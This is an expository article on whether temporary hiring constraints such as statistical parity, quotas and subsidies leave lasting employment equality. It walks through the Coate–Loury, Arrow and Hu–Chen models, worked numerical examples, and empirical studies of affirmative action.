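# Temporary fairness constraints in hiring and their long-run effect on employment equality

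## What a temporary hiring constraint is meant to do

A temporary fairness constraint is a rule that limits, for some years, how employers may choose among applicants from different groups. In the United States, courts, governments and employers have used such rules mostly to bring Black workers and women into jobs that few of them held. The case for a time limit rests on the expectation that once the disadvantaged group has a foothold, employers will keep hiring its members without being required to. The US Supreme Court expressed a similar hope about university admissions in 2003, when it wrote that it expected racial preferences to be unnecessary in 25 years. If a law made employers hire at equal rates from two groups for ten years, the test of this expectation would be whether the equality lasted after the law lapsed.

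Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, noted that economists had mostly studied how much affirmative action (any policy that raises the chances of applicants from a disadvantaged group) explained the rise in Black workers' relative earnings, and had ignored whether the gains could continue without the policy. They also described a popular disagreement, which amounts to two predictions about what employers will believe when the policy ends. Advocates hold that preferences let minority workers show what they can do, so employers' low opinion of them fades. Critics hold that preferences force employers to lower their standards, and that the resulting poor performance confirms the low opinion.

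### What the rules require

The constraint that theorists usually study is statistical parity, the requirement that an employer select each group at the same rate:

Pr(hired | group B) = Pr(hired | group W)

If 300 men and 100 women apply for 40 places, parity gives 30 places to the men and 10 to the women, one in ten of each. American law uses a looser standard, the four-fifths rule, under which a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes this rule as the dominant legal test. The employer would pass with 31 men and 9 women but fail with 32 and 8, because the women's rate of 8 per cent would be only three-quarters of the men's 10.7 per cent. Real selection often fails even this looser test. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study of the screening software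 that the vendor pymetrics supplies to many employers, found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62 per cent of positions, although the vendor tries to remove bias from each of its models.

Other instruments bind employers more tightly or more loosely. A quota reserves a fixed number or share of places, regardless of who applies. A goal is a target that the employer must make a real effort to reach, with no automatic penalty for missing it. US federal contractors had to set such goals under Executive Order 11246. A hiring subsidy pays the employer for each recruit from the group but does not require any such hires. An interview requirement applies only to the shortlist. The National Football League's Rooney Rule, which dates from 2003, requires teams to interview minority candidates for head-coaching vacancies but not to appoint them. These instruments give employers different evidence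 about the group, which matters for what lasts after the constraint is lifted. After some years of compulsory interviews, a firm may only have met members of the group, whereas under a quota it would have seen them do the job.

Group-blind hiring applies one standard to everybody, regardless of group. It does not produce parity when qualifications differ between the groups applying. It is also not reliably blind, because variables such as education and income can act as proxies for group membership, as *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) explains.

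Computer scientists have a related idea, individual fairness, which asks that similar applicants get similar treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave it an exact form. Someone (a regulator, say) publishes a measure d(x, y), running from 0 to 1, of how much two applicants differ for the purposes of the job. The employer's procedure M gives each applicant a probability of getting the job, and it must satisfy

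D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is the distance between the two applicants' probabilities. With only two outcomes, hire or reject, applicants who are 0.1 apart may differ in their chance of the job by at most ten percentage points.

An employer can satisfy parity and still break this rule. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives a small hiring example in which a third of the men and a third of the women get a favourable decision, yet some applicants with similar records get different decisions. Dwork and colleagues also describe a firm that chooses poorly qualified members of a protected group, perhaps to prove a point. That would be the worst way to comply with a temporary rule, since the firm could cite its bad hires to justify returning to its old practices when the rule ended.

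Individual fairness does not guarantee parity either. Dwork and colleagues prove that it does so only when the two groups are similar on the published measure. If one group has had worse schools, treating similar applicants similarly carries the resulting gap in qualifications into hiring. Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, argue that qualifications depend partly on choices people make in light of the hiring they expect, so a procedure can treat every applicant correctly and still leave the groups unequal indefinitely. They propose imposing parity only at entry to the labour market and letting firms hire freely after that.

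### Why employers treat groups differently

Whether a temporary rule can do lasting work depends on what caused the gap. One candidate is plain dislike. In the theory of taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker set out in 1957, an employer gives up some profit to avoid workers from a group, while knowing perfectly well that they are as good as anyone else. Such an employer obeys a parity rule while it is in force and has no reason to keep to it afterwards. Coate and Loury accept this in a footnote: regulation would have to continue until exposure to the group in senior jobs, or the pressure of competition, changed employers' tastes. (If competition did that quickly, there would have been little for the rule to correct.)

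An employer can practice statistical discrimination without disliking any group. Because it cannot see an applicant's skill directly, it judges the applicant partly by what it believes about the applicant's group. The theory began with papers by Edmund Phelps in 1972 and Kenneth Arrow in 1973. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, point out that people often cite the two papers together, although they attribute the inequality to different sources.

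Phelps took the groups to differ from the start, either in average skill or in how well employers can read them. The employer sees a test score y and predicts skill q by averaging the score with the group mean a:

predicted q = (1 − γ)a + γy, where γ = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(error))

The weight γ is the reliability of the test. Suppose both groups average 50, and the test has a reliability of 0.8 for group W but only 0.5 for group B. A W applicant who scores 70 gets a prediction of 66, and a B applicant with the same score gets 60. At a score of 30 the order flips, to 34 against 40. On average, then, noise costs the group nothing, and Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, objected on this ground that Phelps had not explained discrimination in pay at all. The objection has less force for hiring. When applicants far outnumber places, employers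 take only the top of the ranking, and the top belongs disproportionately to the group that they can read better, a result that Fang and Moro credit to Cornell and Welch. (Phelps himself mostly assumed a lower average for Black workers and a *more* reliable test for them. Aigner and Cain found the second assumption unappealing, and later writers have generally worked with the noisier test.)

Arrow started from groups with no differences at all. In his account a firm must spend money to find out whether a worker has the skill that a job needs, so it can offer less to a group in which fewer people have it. If a skilled worker produces f, the test costs r, and a share π of the group is skilled, competition drives the skilled wage to

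w = f − r/π

Take f = 100 and r = 10. Where half the group is skilled, the firm runs two tests for every skilled worker it finds and can pay 80. Where a fifth is skilled, it runs five tests and can pay 50. If unskilled work pays 20, training is worth 60 to members of one group and 30 to members of the other. Now let the cost of training vary from person to person in the same way in both groups, so that half of each could train for less than 60 and a fifth for less than 30. Half of one group trains, a fifth of the other does, and every employer's belief turns out to be correct. Nobody in the story is prejudiced or mistaken. (Fang and Moro spot a loose end: an unskilled worker would not try for the skilled job, because failing the test there pays nothing and unskilled work pays something. Coate and Loury's later model avoids the problem.)

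Researchers still find that employers treat equally qualified applicants differently. For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 American job advertisements, assigning names and credentials at random. In management occupations, Black men, Black women, White women and Hispanic men got 18 to 28 per cent fewer callbacks than otherwise identical White men. A Black man had to send about seven applications for these jobs to get as many callbacks as a White man got from five. The study measured callbacks rather than job offers, and its fieldwork dates from 2016 and 2017.

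In the audit, certain credentials, such as a sales internship or programming and data skills, narrowed the gap by about four percentage points in jobs where employers can screen against checkable criteria, enough to close it on the central estimates. In jobs that call for more subjective judgement, the same credentials had no effect on the gap. Braun and colleagues interpret this difference as a problem of information, in line with Phelps. That seems a fair reading, though dislike can also influence decisions more where judgement is subjective.

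A temporary rule can have a lasting effect only if it changes whatever caused the gap. Dislike of a group may or may not soften with exposure. A difference in average skill that arose at school will still exist when the rule ends, and a noisy test will be as noisy as before unless the employer has developed a better one. Arrow's case is more hopeful because the gap persists only through a cycle in which employers' low opinion of a group discourages its members from training, and their lack of training confirms that opinion. A rule that makes training worthwhile can raise the share who train, and employers' better opinion of the group can then sustain itself. But Fang and Moro report that in most models unequal outcomes remain possible even when employers fully comply. The best-known example is Coate and Loury's patronizing equilibrium, in which employers comply only by holding one group to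 a lower standard and the rule can never safely end.

### Steady states and tipping points

Each of Arrow's groups is in a steady state, a situation that reproduces itself from one period to the next when nothing outside changes. A steady state is stable if the market returns to it after a small disturbance. A weak or brief policy is a small disturbance, so its effects will fade if the steady state is stable. Hu and Chen therefore require a constraint to move the market out of its present steady state and put it on a path to a better one.

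A toy equation shows what this involves. Let x be the share of a group that is qualified, and let it change each period according to

x(next) = x + 2(x − 0.2)(x − 0.5)(0.8 − x) + u

where u is the push from the constraint. The numbers are purely illustrative. With no push, x stays put at 0.2, at 0.5 and at 0.8. Start a little away from 0.2 or 0.8 and the share drifts back, so those two are stable. Start a little away from 0.5 and it drifts further off, down to 0.2 or up to 0.8. The value 0.5 is the tipping point, the level that separates starting points leading to an unequal outcome from those leading to an equal one (if the other group already sits at 0.8).

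If the group starts at a share of 0.2 under a rule with u = 0.05, its share rises to 0.25, 0.29, 0.32, 0.35, 0.38, 0.41, 0.44 and, in the eighth period, 0.48. If the rule is lifted then, the share falls back to 0.2, but if the rule stays for one more period, the share reaches 0.53 and then rises to 0.8 without it.

However, a longer rule cannot make up for a push that is too weak. With u = 0.02, the share rises slowly towards 0.30 and stalls, because the downward pull there is also exactly 0.02. The pull is strongest near x = 0.33, at about 0.0208 per period, and a smaller push will never carry the group past that point, however long the rule lasts.

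Real tipping points, if they exist, are surely less tidy. In *Collective Reputation and the Dynamics of Statistical Discrimination* (Kim and Loury, 2018), workers decide whether to train based on when they expect employers to start giving their group the benefit of the doubt. If the group's standing is low enough, that date is too distant for training to be worthwhile, and the group cannot recover however optimistic its workers are. Kim and Loury call this range the reputation trap. In a band above it, the group can either recover or decline, depending on expectations. The toy equation also assumes that u is positive, but u could be zero or negative if a rule leads employers to lower their standards and so weakens the reason to train.

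### Three outcomes that all count as persistence

Writers who call a temporary measure's effects "persistent" can mean that the gain held steady, kept growing, or faded slowly enough for some of it to remain. All three differ from reversion, a return to the old gap, but they support different policies.

Miller and Segal (2012), in *Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?*, studied affirmative action plans imposed on American police departments from outside after discrimination lawsuits. They found no erosion of Black employment gains in the fifteen years after the plans ended. Growth did slow once a plan ended, however, so departments fell short of the gains they might have made if the plans had continued.

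Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, found that the Black share of employees at US federal contractors rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points in the five years after an establishment first came under regulation, and continued to rise at a similar pace after regulation stopped. He attributes this partly to better screening methods that employers adopted under the rule.

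The nearest example of a slow fade comes from universities. Long and Bateman followed selected public universities in states that banned racial preferences in *Long-Run Changes in Underrepresentation After Affirmative Action Bans in Public Universities*. According to JBHE's *The Long-Term Impact of State Affirmative Action Bans on Black Enrollments* (2020), Black, Hispanic and Native American students' share of enrolment at 19 universities was 15.7 percentage points below their share of the state's high-school graduates in the year before a ban. The gap was 16.8 points in the year after the ban and 17.9 points later on. Part of that widening may reflect changes in the population of school-leavers rather than in admissions, and evidence from universities may not apply to hiring.

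A slow decline is easy to mistake for a lasting gain. In the toy equation, the group's share is certain to fall back to its starting level of 0.2 once the rule ends after eight periods, but it drops by only 0.3 of a percentage point in the first period after release. The share is still 0.46 five periods after release and 0.41, about double its starting level, after ten. It takes about twenty periods to come within four percentage points of that level.

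## Models in which employers' beliefs shape workers' investment

Coate and Loury adapted Arrow's self-confirming cycle to study whether gains can outlast the policy. They moved the cycle's effect from pay to promotion because unequal pay for the same work is illegal and fairly easy to detect. In their model, everyone in the same job earns the same amount, and employers who think poorly of a group give its members the better job less often.

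### How a low opinion confirms itself

Every worker belongs to group W or group B and has a personal cost of training, c. Costs follow the same distribution in both groups. Knowing c, the worker decides whether to train, which can mean anything from studying hard at school to acquiring good work habits. Each employer then meets a random batch of workers. It sees a worker's group and a score θ between 0 and 1 (from a test, an interview or a trial period), but not whether the worker has trained. It gives each worker either a routine job, which anyone can do, or a better job, which only trained workers do well. The better job is worth v to every worker. The employer gains g from each trained worker it assigns to the better job and loses l from each untrained one.

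Trained workers tend to score higher. If the employer believes that a share π of the group has trained, Bayes' rule gives the probability p that a worker with score θ has done so:

p = πf_q(θ) / [πf_q(θ) + (1 − π)f_u(θ)]

where f_q(θ) and f_u(θ) measure how often trained and untrained workers get that score. Promotion pays when p × g ≥ (1 − p) × l, so the employer sets a cut-off s and promotes everyone who reaches it. The better its opinion of the group, the lower the cut-off. Two workers with the same score can therefore end up in different jobs.

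A worker who expects the cut-off s will train if

c ≤ v × [Pr(score ≥ s | trained) − Pr(score ≥ s | untrained)]

The bracket is the amount by which training raises a worker's chance of promotion. It is zero if employers promote everybody or nobody, and it peaks at a standard in between, which might be called the most motivating cut-off. Most of what follows depends on this rise and fall. Easing a very strict standard gives a group more reason to train, while easing an already lenient one gives it less.

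In equilibrium, workers respond to employers' beliefs in ways that make those beliefs true. More than one belief can be self-confirming, so employers may hold a more favorable belief about group W than about group B even though the groups started out identical. No single employer can break the pattern, since workers do not know which employer they will meet. Coate and Loury show that both workers and employers do better under the more favorable belief. Foster and Vohra (1992), in *An Economic Argument for Affirmative Action*, had already reached a similar result and used it to argue for affirmative action, reasoning that if discrimination leaves everyone worse off, ending it need not harm anyone.

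Coate and Loury's example has three possible test results. Trained workers either pass or get an unclear result, and untrained workers either fail or get an unclear result. Workers' training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the better job is worth 1 to a worker, that 60 per cent of trained workers and 20 per cent of untrained workers get an unclear result, and that an employer gains 1 from a good promotion and loses 3 from a bad one. The employer will then promote workers with unclear results only if at least half the group has trained.

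If employers promote on unclear scores, a trained worker is certain to get the better job and an untrained one has a 20 per cent chance. Training is therefore worth 0.8, so 80 per cent of workers train, and the employers' generosity is justified. If employers promote only on a pass, a trained worker has a 40 per cent chance of the better job and an untrained one has none. Only 40 per cent then train, so the employers' strictness is also justified. If group W is in the generous equilibrium and group B is in the strict one, 84 per cent of group W and 16 per cent of group B get the better job.

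### What an equal-promotion rule changes

The simplest remedy would be to require the same cut-off for everybody, regardless of group. Both groups would then train at the same rate. Coate and Loury set this aside because a regulator would need to see everything the employer saw to enforce it. They give the example of an outsider trying to judge whether two tenure decisions met the same standard. A regulator can count promotions, however, so they study statistical parity, which here means that the same share of each group must get the better job.

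An employer with a lower opinion of group B can comply with the constraint by lowering group B's cut-off, raising group W's, or both. It acts as if it paid a tax of γ/λ on each promotion from group W and received a subsidy of γ/(1 − λ) for each promotion from group B, where λ is group W's share of the workforce and γ is the constraint's marginal cost to the employer. When group B is small, the subsidy per promotion is large, and the employer complies almost entirely by lowering group B's cut-off.

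If employers held group B to a very strict standard, the rule can lead more of its members to train, as advocates hope, and employers then need less leniency to comply. But the cut-off may fall below the level that most encourages training. Group B's members then expect promotion whether or not they train, so fewer of them do, and employers have to stay lenient to meet the rule. In this outcome, called the patronizing equilibrium, the groups have equal promotion rates but unequal skills.

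Coate and Loury show that the rule succeeds if ρ(s), the share of a group that gets the better job once its members have adjusted their training to the cut-off s, always falls as s rises, from 1 to 0. Raising s directly lowers ρ because fewer workers clear the cut-off, but it may also encourage training, which helps more of them clear it. The condition holds if the direct effect outweighs the training effect at every cut-off. Two groups with equal promotion rates must then face the same cut-off, so they train at the same rate, employers think equally well of both, and lifting the rule changes nothing.

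As a rough guide, they suggest that the condition holds if scores reveal little about training, or if training would be a poor investment for the average worker even at the cut-off that most encourages it. Both cases seem to describe a labour market that works poorly. They also concede in a footnote that equality may come from employers thinking less of group W instead of more of group B.

Coate and Loury's general theorem covers the opposite case. If ρ rises anywhere below the most motivating cut-off, the score distributions are smooth, and nobody trains for free, then a patronizing equilibrium exists for some range of payoffs and group sizes. If it exists at one value of λ, it also exists at every higher value. The theorem does not show how common the necessary payoffs are. Coate and Loury judge the circumstances for success and for failure to be "equally plausible", but they do not prove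 this.

### The three-score example under the rule

From here on, let W and B also stand for the share of each group that has trained. Provided group B is small enough, employers leave their treatment of group W alone. They promote every member of group B with a pass or an unclear score, and then add just enough of those who failed to equalise the rates. The share of failing workers they promote is

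a = (W − B)/(1 − B)

A worker who skips training and fails now has a chance a of promotion anyway, so training is worth only (1 − a)W to group B. Because costs run evenly from 0 to 1, that value is also the share who train:

B(next) = (1 − a)W = W(1 − W)/(1 − B)

B stays constant at two values, W and 1 − W. Near parity, the remaining gap is multiplied by about W/(1 − W) each period, so parity is stable only if W is below 0.5. This matches the rough guide above, since the average training cost is 0.5 and W is also the value of training under the best incentives.

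| Group W's trained share | Group B's trained share, period by period | Comes to rest at | After repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.10, 0.27, 0.33, 0.36, 0.37 ... | 0.4 | stays at 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.10, 0.18, 0.19, 0.20 ... | 0.2 | usually returns to 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.40, 0.27, 0.22, 0.20 ... | 0.2 | returns to 0.4 |

Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd (2013) tested these cases in the laboratory in *Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota*, and call them benign, patronizing and worsening. In the benign case, employers at first promote a third of the failing workers in group B, and this share falls to zero as the group's training catches up. The rule could end early, because once B passes the tipping point (the level at which employers promote workers with unclear scores without being required to), the group reaches 0.4 without further help.

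In the patronizing case, the trained share doubles, but employers end up promoting three in four of the workers who fail. If employers promote workers with unclear scores only when they believe that more than 20 per cent of the group has trained, repeal returns B's trained share to 10 per cent. If their threshold is between 10 and 20 per cent, repeal leads them to stop promoting workers who fail, but they still promote those with unclear scores, and B's trained share rises to 80 per cent. Coate and Loury allow for this kind of outcome, so a patronizing equilibrium does not always require a permanent rule.

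The figures given earlier illustrate the worsening case. Promotions in group B jump from 16 to 84 per cent as soon as employers comply, while the share who train falls by half. After repeal, promotions fall back to 16 per cent and training rises back to 40 per cent. Judged by employment figures alone, the rule would look like a complete success until it ended. A better starting point would not help. With W at 0.8, even a group at 0.79 falls to 0.2 under the rule, although it would have risen to 0.8 without it.

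Group size matters because an employer can also comply by holding back members of group W. Promoting failing members of group B is the cheaper way only if

λ > 1 / [p(1 + g/l)]

where p is the probability that a member of group W with an unclear score has trained. With the illustrative figures p is 0.92, and group W must make up more than 81 per cent of the workforce. Take 850 workers from group W and 150 from group B. Narrowing the gap by one percentage point means promoting 1.5 failing workers at a loss of 3 each, or 4.5 in all. Doing it from the other side means holding back 8.5 workers with unclear scores, each worth 0.69 in expected profit, or 5.9 in all. With 800 and 200 workers the costs are 6 and 5.5, and the employer would rather hold people back. On these payoffs the pessimistic result applies to a small minority, and it would not carry over to women in an occupation where they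 are half the applicants.

The model assumes that employers' beliefs follow last period's training rate and that workers foresee exactly how employers will treat them. Both simplifications are somewhat doubtful. Fang and Moro wrote in 2010 that theorists still poorly understood how temporary measures change stereotypes over time, a gap that Hu and Chen later tried to fill with their model. The model also holds the test fixed, which leaves out the improved screening that Miller describes.

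### Subsidies, bonuses and gradual targets

Coate and Loury's preferred alternative is to reward members of group B directly for getting the better job. This bonus makes training more attractive whatever cut-off employers set, but it must be large enough to have a lasting effect. In the example where B starts at 0.4, a bonus worth 20 per cent of the job's value raises the trained share to 0.48, just short of the half that employers require before they promote on unclear scores, and the share drops back when the bonus ends. A 30 per cent bonus raises it to 0.52, so employers begin to promote on unclear scores. Everyone then trains while the bonus lasts, and the share settles at 0.8 after it ends.

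Paying employers is riskier. In the three-score example, a moderate subsidy of 0.5 per promotion would work, because promoting workers with unclear scores would become worth the risk while promoting those with failing scores would stay unprofitable. A subsidy above 3 would make it profitable to promote everybody, so nobody would train. Coate and Loury show that when employers' standard for group W is already below the cut-off that most motivates workers to train, no employer subsidy can make employers think as well of group B as of group W. They prefer bonuses for workers except when employers promote nobody from group B. In that case, its members will not train for a bonus they never expect to collect, and employer subsidies fail too, so Coate and Loury think an equal-promotion rule may be the only option.

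Fang and Moro describe two further designs. In a companion paper by Coate and Loury, where employers are also prejudiced, targets that rise gradually may do better than requiring parity immediately. The three-score example suggests one reason. If the rule at first required employers to promote only 52 per cent of group B, they could meet it by promoting those with a pass or an unclear score. No failing worker would be promoted, so 80 per cent of the group would train, and parity would follow without any patronizing. Chung (1999) proposed offering workers unemployment insurance when they decide whether to train. They would buy it only if they expected employers to turn them away, and enough purchases would trigger a hiring subsidy for the whole group. Since the subsidy appears only when workers expect rejection, it cannot sustain a patronizing equilibrium.

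Modest targets are also risky when the groups really differ. Suppose worse schools make training more expensive for group B, and employers hold no stereotype beyond that fact. If both groups already face lenient standards, forcing employers to narrow the promotion gap even slightly widens the skill gap, because it moves group B's standard further from the level that most motivates workers to train and group W's closer to it. If both groups face strict standards, the same policy narrows both gaps.

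In *Screening Workers with Affirmative Action*, Huang (2026) takes a more favourable view of employer subsidies. His model is based on the Work Opportunity Tax Credit, a US federal scheme worth about 40 per cent of the first $6,000 in wages for recruits from groups such as veterans and former prisoners. An employer offers a menu of contracts, each pairing a wage with an amount of output. Workers differ in how hard they find the work, and members of the protected group can choose whether to prove their membership. If members tend to find the work harder than others do, the employer writes separate contracts for them and sets a higher limit on how hard a member can find the work and still be hired. The credit raises that limit. If members tend to find the work easier, the employer offers both groups the same contracts when there is no credit. With the credit, it offers the groups different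 contracts only for workers who find the work relatively easy.

In both cases, the credit cannot leave a protected worker with a worse contract, because the worker can always take the ordinary one. Huang contrasts this with Coate and Loury's result, but the two do not really conflict. Workers in his model have fixed costs and do not decide whether to train, so a lower standard cannot do harm by affecting that decision. Because there is no training decision, the model also gives no reason to expect the extra hiring to outlast the credit.

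### When the market sets wages

Coate and Loury fixed wages outside their model and doubted that this affected their results about beliefs. Moro and Norman (2003), in *Affirmative action in a competitive economy*, let firms compete for workers and found that a quota may still "fail", leaving the groups treated differently. They also found that a quota can hurt group B in a new way. Under the quota, the last member of group B to get the better job is less likely to have trained, so is worth less to the firm. Competition rules out a sudden jump in pay at the cut-off, so this worker's low wage also becomes the wage of everyone in group B who stays in the routine job. Fang and Moro explain that these workers earn less than they produce, while those in group W earn more than they produce. But the steeper rise in pay also gives group B more reason to train, so the net effect could go either way.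 Also requiring equal average pay within each job would restore equality in the model, though they doubt that this would be easy to apply in a more complex economy.

Once firms need both kinds of worker, the groups' interests also diverge. When more of group W trains, skilled work becomes less scarce and training pays group B less, so group W can benefit from the other group's low training. That weakens Foster and Vohra's case, which relied on everyone losing from discrimination. In an example of Norman's that Fang and Moro work through, half the jobs need no skill. Training only one group produces the same output at half the training cost, and a planner could share out the saving so that both groups gain. (Any arbitrary label would serve as well as race.)

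Hiring preferences may have weakened the incentive to train in Malaysia. From 1970, its New Economic Policy reserved relatively well-paid public jobs for Malays. The wage gap between Malays and the Chinese minority had been narrowing, but it seems to have widened afterwards. Fang and Norman (2006) explain this with a model in which public employers hire without regard to skill, so better access to public jobs makes training less worthwhile. The excluded group can then end up earning more. The model fits Malaysia's wage trend, but one country's trend is not enough to show that the explanation is correct.

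### Replies in which quotas work

In *A Search Model of Statistical Discrimination* (2020), a quota that equalises the proportion of men and women in high-tech jobs leaves only steady states in which both are treated alike. Workers in this model decide whether to accept a low-tech job, and the quota gives women less reason to do so. In Coate and Loury's model, workers instead decide whether to train before entering the market, and easier access to jobs can discourage them from training. *A Search Model of Statistical Discrimination* does not work out the path to the new steady state, so it leaves open how long the quota would have to last.

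Echenique and Li (2022), in *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination*, also find that a quota can work. Their employer must choose which of two candidates, Michael and Wendy, to promote, and learning which is more productive takes attention. In a numerical example, Michael makes an effort and has an 80 per cent chance of being productive, while Wendy does not and has a 60 per cent chance. To save attention, the employer promotes Michael 98 per cent of the time when he is better, 74 per cent when they are equal and 9 per cent when she is better. Effort would add 8.1 percentage points to Wendy's chance of promotion, whereas slacking would lower Michael's by 9.8. If the cost of effort falls between those values, Michael makes the effort, Wendy does not, and the employer benefits from the bias.

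A quota that gives both candidates the same chance of promotion eliminates every equilibrium of this sort and creates no patronizing one. The employer may not welcome the quota, however, because at some intermediate costs of attention discrimination is most profitable, and in the impartial alternative neither candidate makes an effort. The quota would then produce equality at a low level of effort, and the employer would have a motive to discriminate again once it ended.

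Supporters of quotas often add that early recruits act as role models. Fang and Moro summarise a model by Chung (2000) in which workers are unsure how well the market rewards trained members of their group. When one of them gets a good job, the others become more optimistic and more of them train. This works only if workers learn something new from the appointment, and once they know about a preference policy, they learn nothing more from an appointment made under it. Chung makes an exception for jobs that require know-how specific to the group, where so few members have held such jobs that nobody knows what the know-how is worth.

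In most of these models employers' beliefs are accurate, if only because workers respond to them. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) instead assumes that people misjudge a group's average ability and then learn from results how much its members' effort achieves. A rule that lets assessors see group membership but makes them assess every group with the same intensity leads to a single equilibrium, which is still distorted by an amount on the scale of the original misjudgement. A period of equal assessment would therefore not by itself correct the error.

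## The Hu and Chen model of a constraint at the entry to the labour market

Coate and Loury gave both groups the same training costs and traced the inequality to employers' beliefs. Hu and Chen give both groups the same spread of ability but assume that the same training costs more in the disadvantaged group, whose members have fewer resources. The difference in cost depends on each group's reputation, the share of its members who have recently produced good results at work. When a group's reputation rises, training costs its next generation less, more of them become qualified, and their results raise the reputation further. A poor reputation can persist for the same reason. Hu and Chen argue that statistical parity at the point of entry closes the gap, and that employers will then hire equally of their own accord.

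Hu and Chen call the entry stage the Temporary Labor Market. "Temporary" refers to the short first jobs in this market, which Hu (2017), in *Bias and Diversity II*, compares to internships and trainee posts. The parity rule applies there to every new cohort and has no set end date. It lapses only when employers would take the same share of each group without it.

### From training to reputation

Workers train before they look for a job. The cost rises with the amount of training, and is lower for abler workers and for members of a group with a better reputation. Training raises a worker's chance of being qualified but does not guarantee it. Entry employers see how much training an applicant has and which group the applicant belongs to. They hire a fixed share of all workers, and the parity rule requires them to hire that same share of each group. Hu and Chen apply the rule at this stage because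 a worker who is not hired here can never compete for a skilled job.

To fill the places, employers set a separate training standard for each group. Workers train exactly up to the standard if the skilled wage is worth the cost, and otherwise do not train. The standard therefore settles at the most training that the last successful applicant would find worthwhile. Suppose a skilled job is worth 80 to a worker, and a month of training costs the last successful applicant 4 in group W and 5 in group B. Group W's standard is then 20 months and group B's is 16. Each group sends its ablest members, so the hires are equally able, but fewer of group B's are qualified. If group B's reputation rises until a month of training also costs its last successful applicant 4, its standard rises to 20 months and the rule no longer affects hiring.

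This mechanism differs from the one behind the patronizing equilibrium, where workers stopped training because they would be promoted anyway. Here the number of places is fixed, so applicants still have to match the training of rivals from their own group.

Once hired, a worker chooses between high and low effort. High effort makes a good result more likely but is more burdensome, especially for the unqualified. After a while the worker moves to the later market, which Hu and Chen call the Permanent Labor Market. No fairness constraint applies there, and firms hire on individual track records. They want workers who always choose high effort, so they require a success rate close to the one high effort produces, with an allowance for bad luck that shrinks as the record lengthens. If high effort succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the allowance under the formula in the proof is just under 9 percentage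 points after 100 results and about 3 after 1,000.

A qualified worker who does not work hard and succeeds half the time soon fails this test. As in their first job, workers therefore work hard whenever the extra chance of earning the wage is worth the effort.

One equation then covers both stages. For each group,

g(next) = pH[1 − F(Q)q − F(U)(1 − q)] + pQ F(Q)q + pU F(U)(1 − q)

where

- g is the share of the group's hired workers who produce good results, and q is the share who are qualified
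- pH is the chance of a good result with high effort
- pQ and pU are the chances with low effort, for qualified and unqualified workers
- F(Q) and F(U) are the shares of qualified and unqualified workers who are not able enough for high effort to pay.

The first term covers workers who work hard, and the other two cover those who do not. For example, if pH = 0.9, pQ = 0.5, pU = 0.3, F(U) = 0.6 and F(Q) = 0.3, then 78 per cent of qualified workers and 54 per cent of unqualified workers produce good results.

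A group's reputation is its share of good results among all members, hired or not, averaged over a number of past periods. (The printed formula also multiplies this share by the group's share of the population, which would give a small group a worse reputation even if its results were equally good, but the proof leaves this factor out.) The reputation sets the next generation's training costs, and the process repeats.

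### Why the gap narrows

According to Theorem 3.1, a market under the parity rule converges from any starting point to one stable steady state, in which the groups have equal reputations and there is a single wage. The proof tracks the gap between the groups through the cycle in two steps.

The first step runs from qualifications to results. Both groups' hires have the same abilities and face the same wage, so F(Q) and F(U) are the same for both, and only q differs. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

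gap in results = e × gap in qualifications, where e = |F(U)(pH − pU) − F(Q)(pH − pQ)|

Each of the two products lies between 0 and 1, so e is below 1. With the illustrative figures it is 0.36 − 0.12 = 0.24, and a gap of 0.40 in qualifications becomes a gap of 0.096 in results. The gap shrinks because many unqualified workers make up for their lack of training by working hard. (The absolute value covers an odd case that the model allows, in which qualified workers coast so much more that they do worse.)

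The second step links results to the next generation's qualifications. Parity gives both groups the same hiring rate, so their reputations differ only as much as their results do. Hu and Chen state that the gap in qualifications is no wider than the gap in results. A full cycle therefore multiplies the gap by at most 0.24, so a gap of 0.096 shrinks to at most 0.023. The Banach fixed-point theorem completes the proof, because repeating a rule that always shrinks distances by at least a fixed proportion leads to the same point from any start.

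The table shows the strongest feedback that the proof allows, where the qualified share in the next period equals the share of good results in this period. At the start, 80 per cent of group W and 40 per cent of group B are qualified.

| Round | Good results, group W | Good results, group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.2% | 63.6% | 9.6 |
| 2 | 71.6% | 69.3% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 71.2% | 70.6% | 0.6 |
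| Limit | 71.1% | 71.1% | 0 |

Most of the convergence comes from group B's improvement, but group W also loses about two points.

Hu and Chen's first version of the model, in the workshop paper *Fairness at Equilibrium in the Labor Market* (2017), lacked the second step. It used the same qualified share for both groups, so equal results followed at once, and group B's reputation only had to catch up as older cohorts dropped out of the average. The 2018 version lets the qualified shares differ, which is more realistic but makes the theorem depend on how strongly qualifications respond to reputation.

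### Who gains from parity

Theorem 3.2 states that the parity steady state Pareto-dominates the unequal steady states that can arise under group-blind hiring and under statistical discrimination, meaning that it leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off. The result holds when employers want more skilled workers than they can find and already pay the maximum wage.

Training costs group B more, so under group-blind hiring its members need more ability to reach the common standard. For example, if two groups of equal size are each ranked by ability from 0 to 100, a group-blind standard might admit members of group W from 50 and members of group B only from 70, while parity might admit everyone above 60 in both groups. If only qualified workers ranked above 65 can keep a skilled job in the later market, members of group W ranked between 50 and 60 lose their places under a switch to parity,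 but they could not have kept a skilled job anyway. Qualified members of group B ranked between 65 and 70 gain careers, and firms gain good workers they had been turning away.

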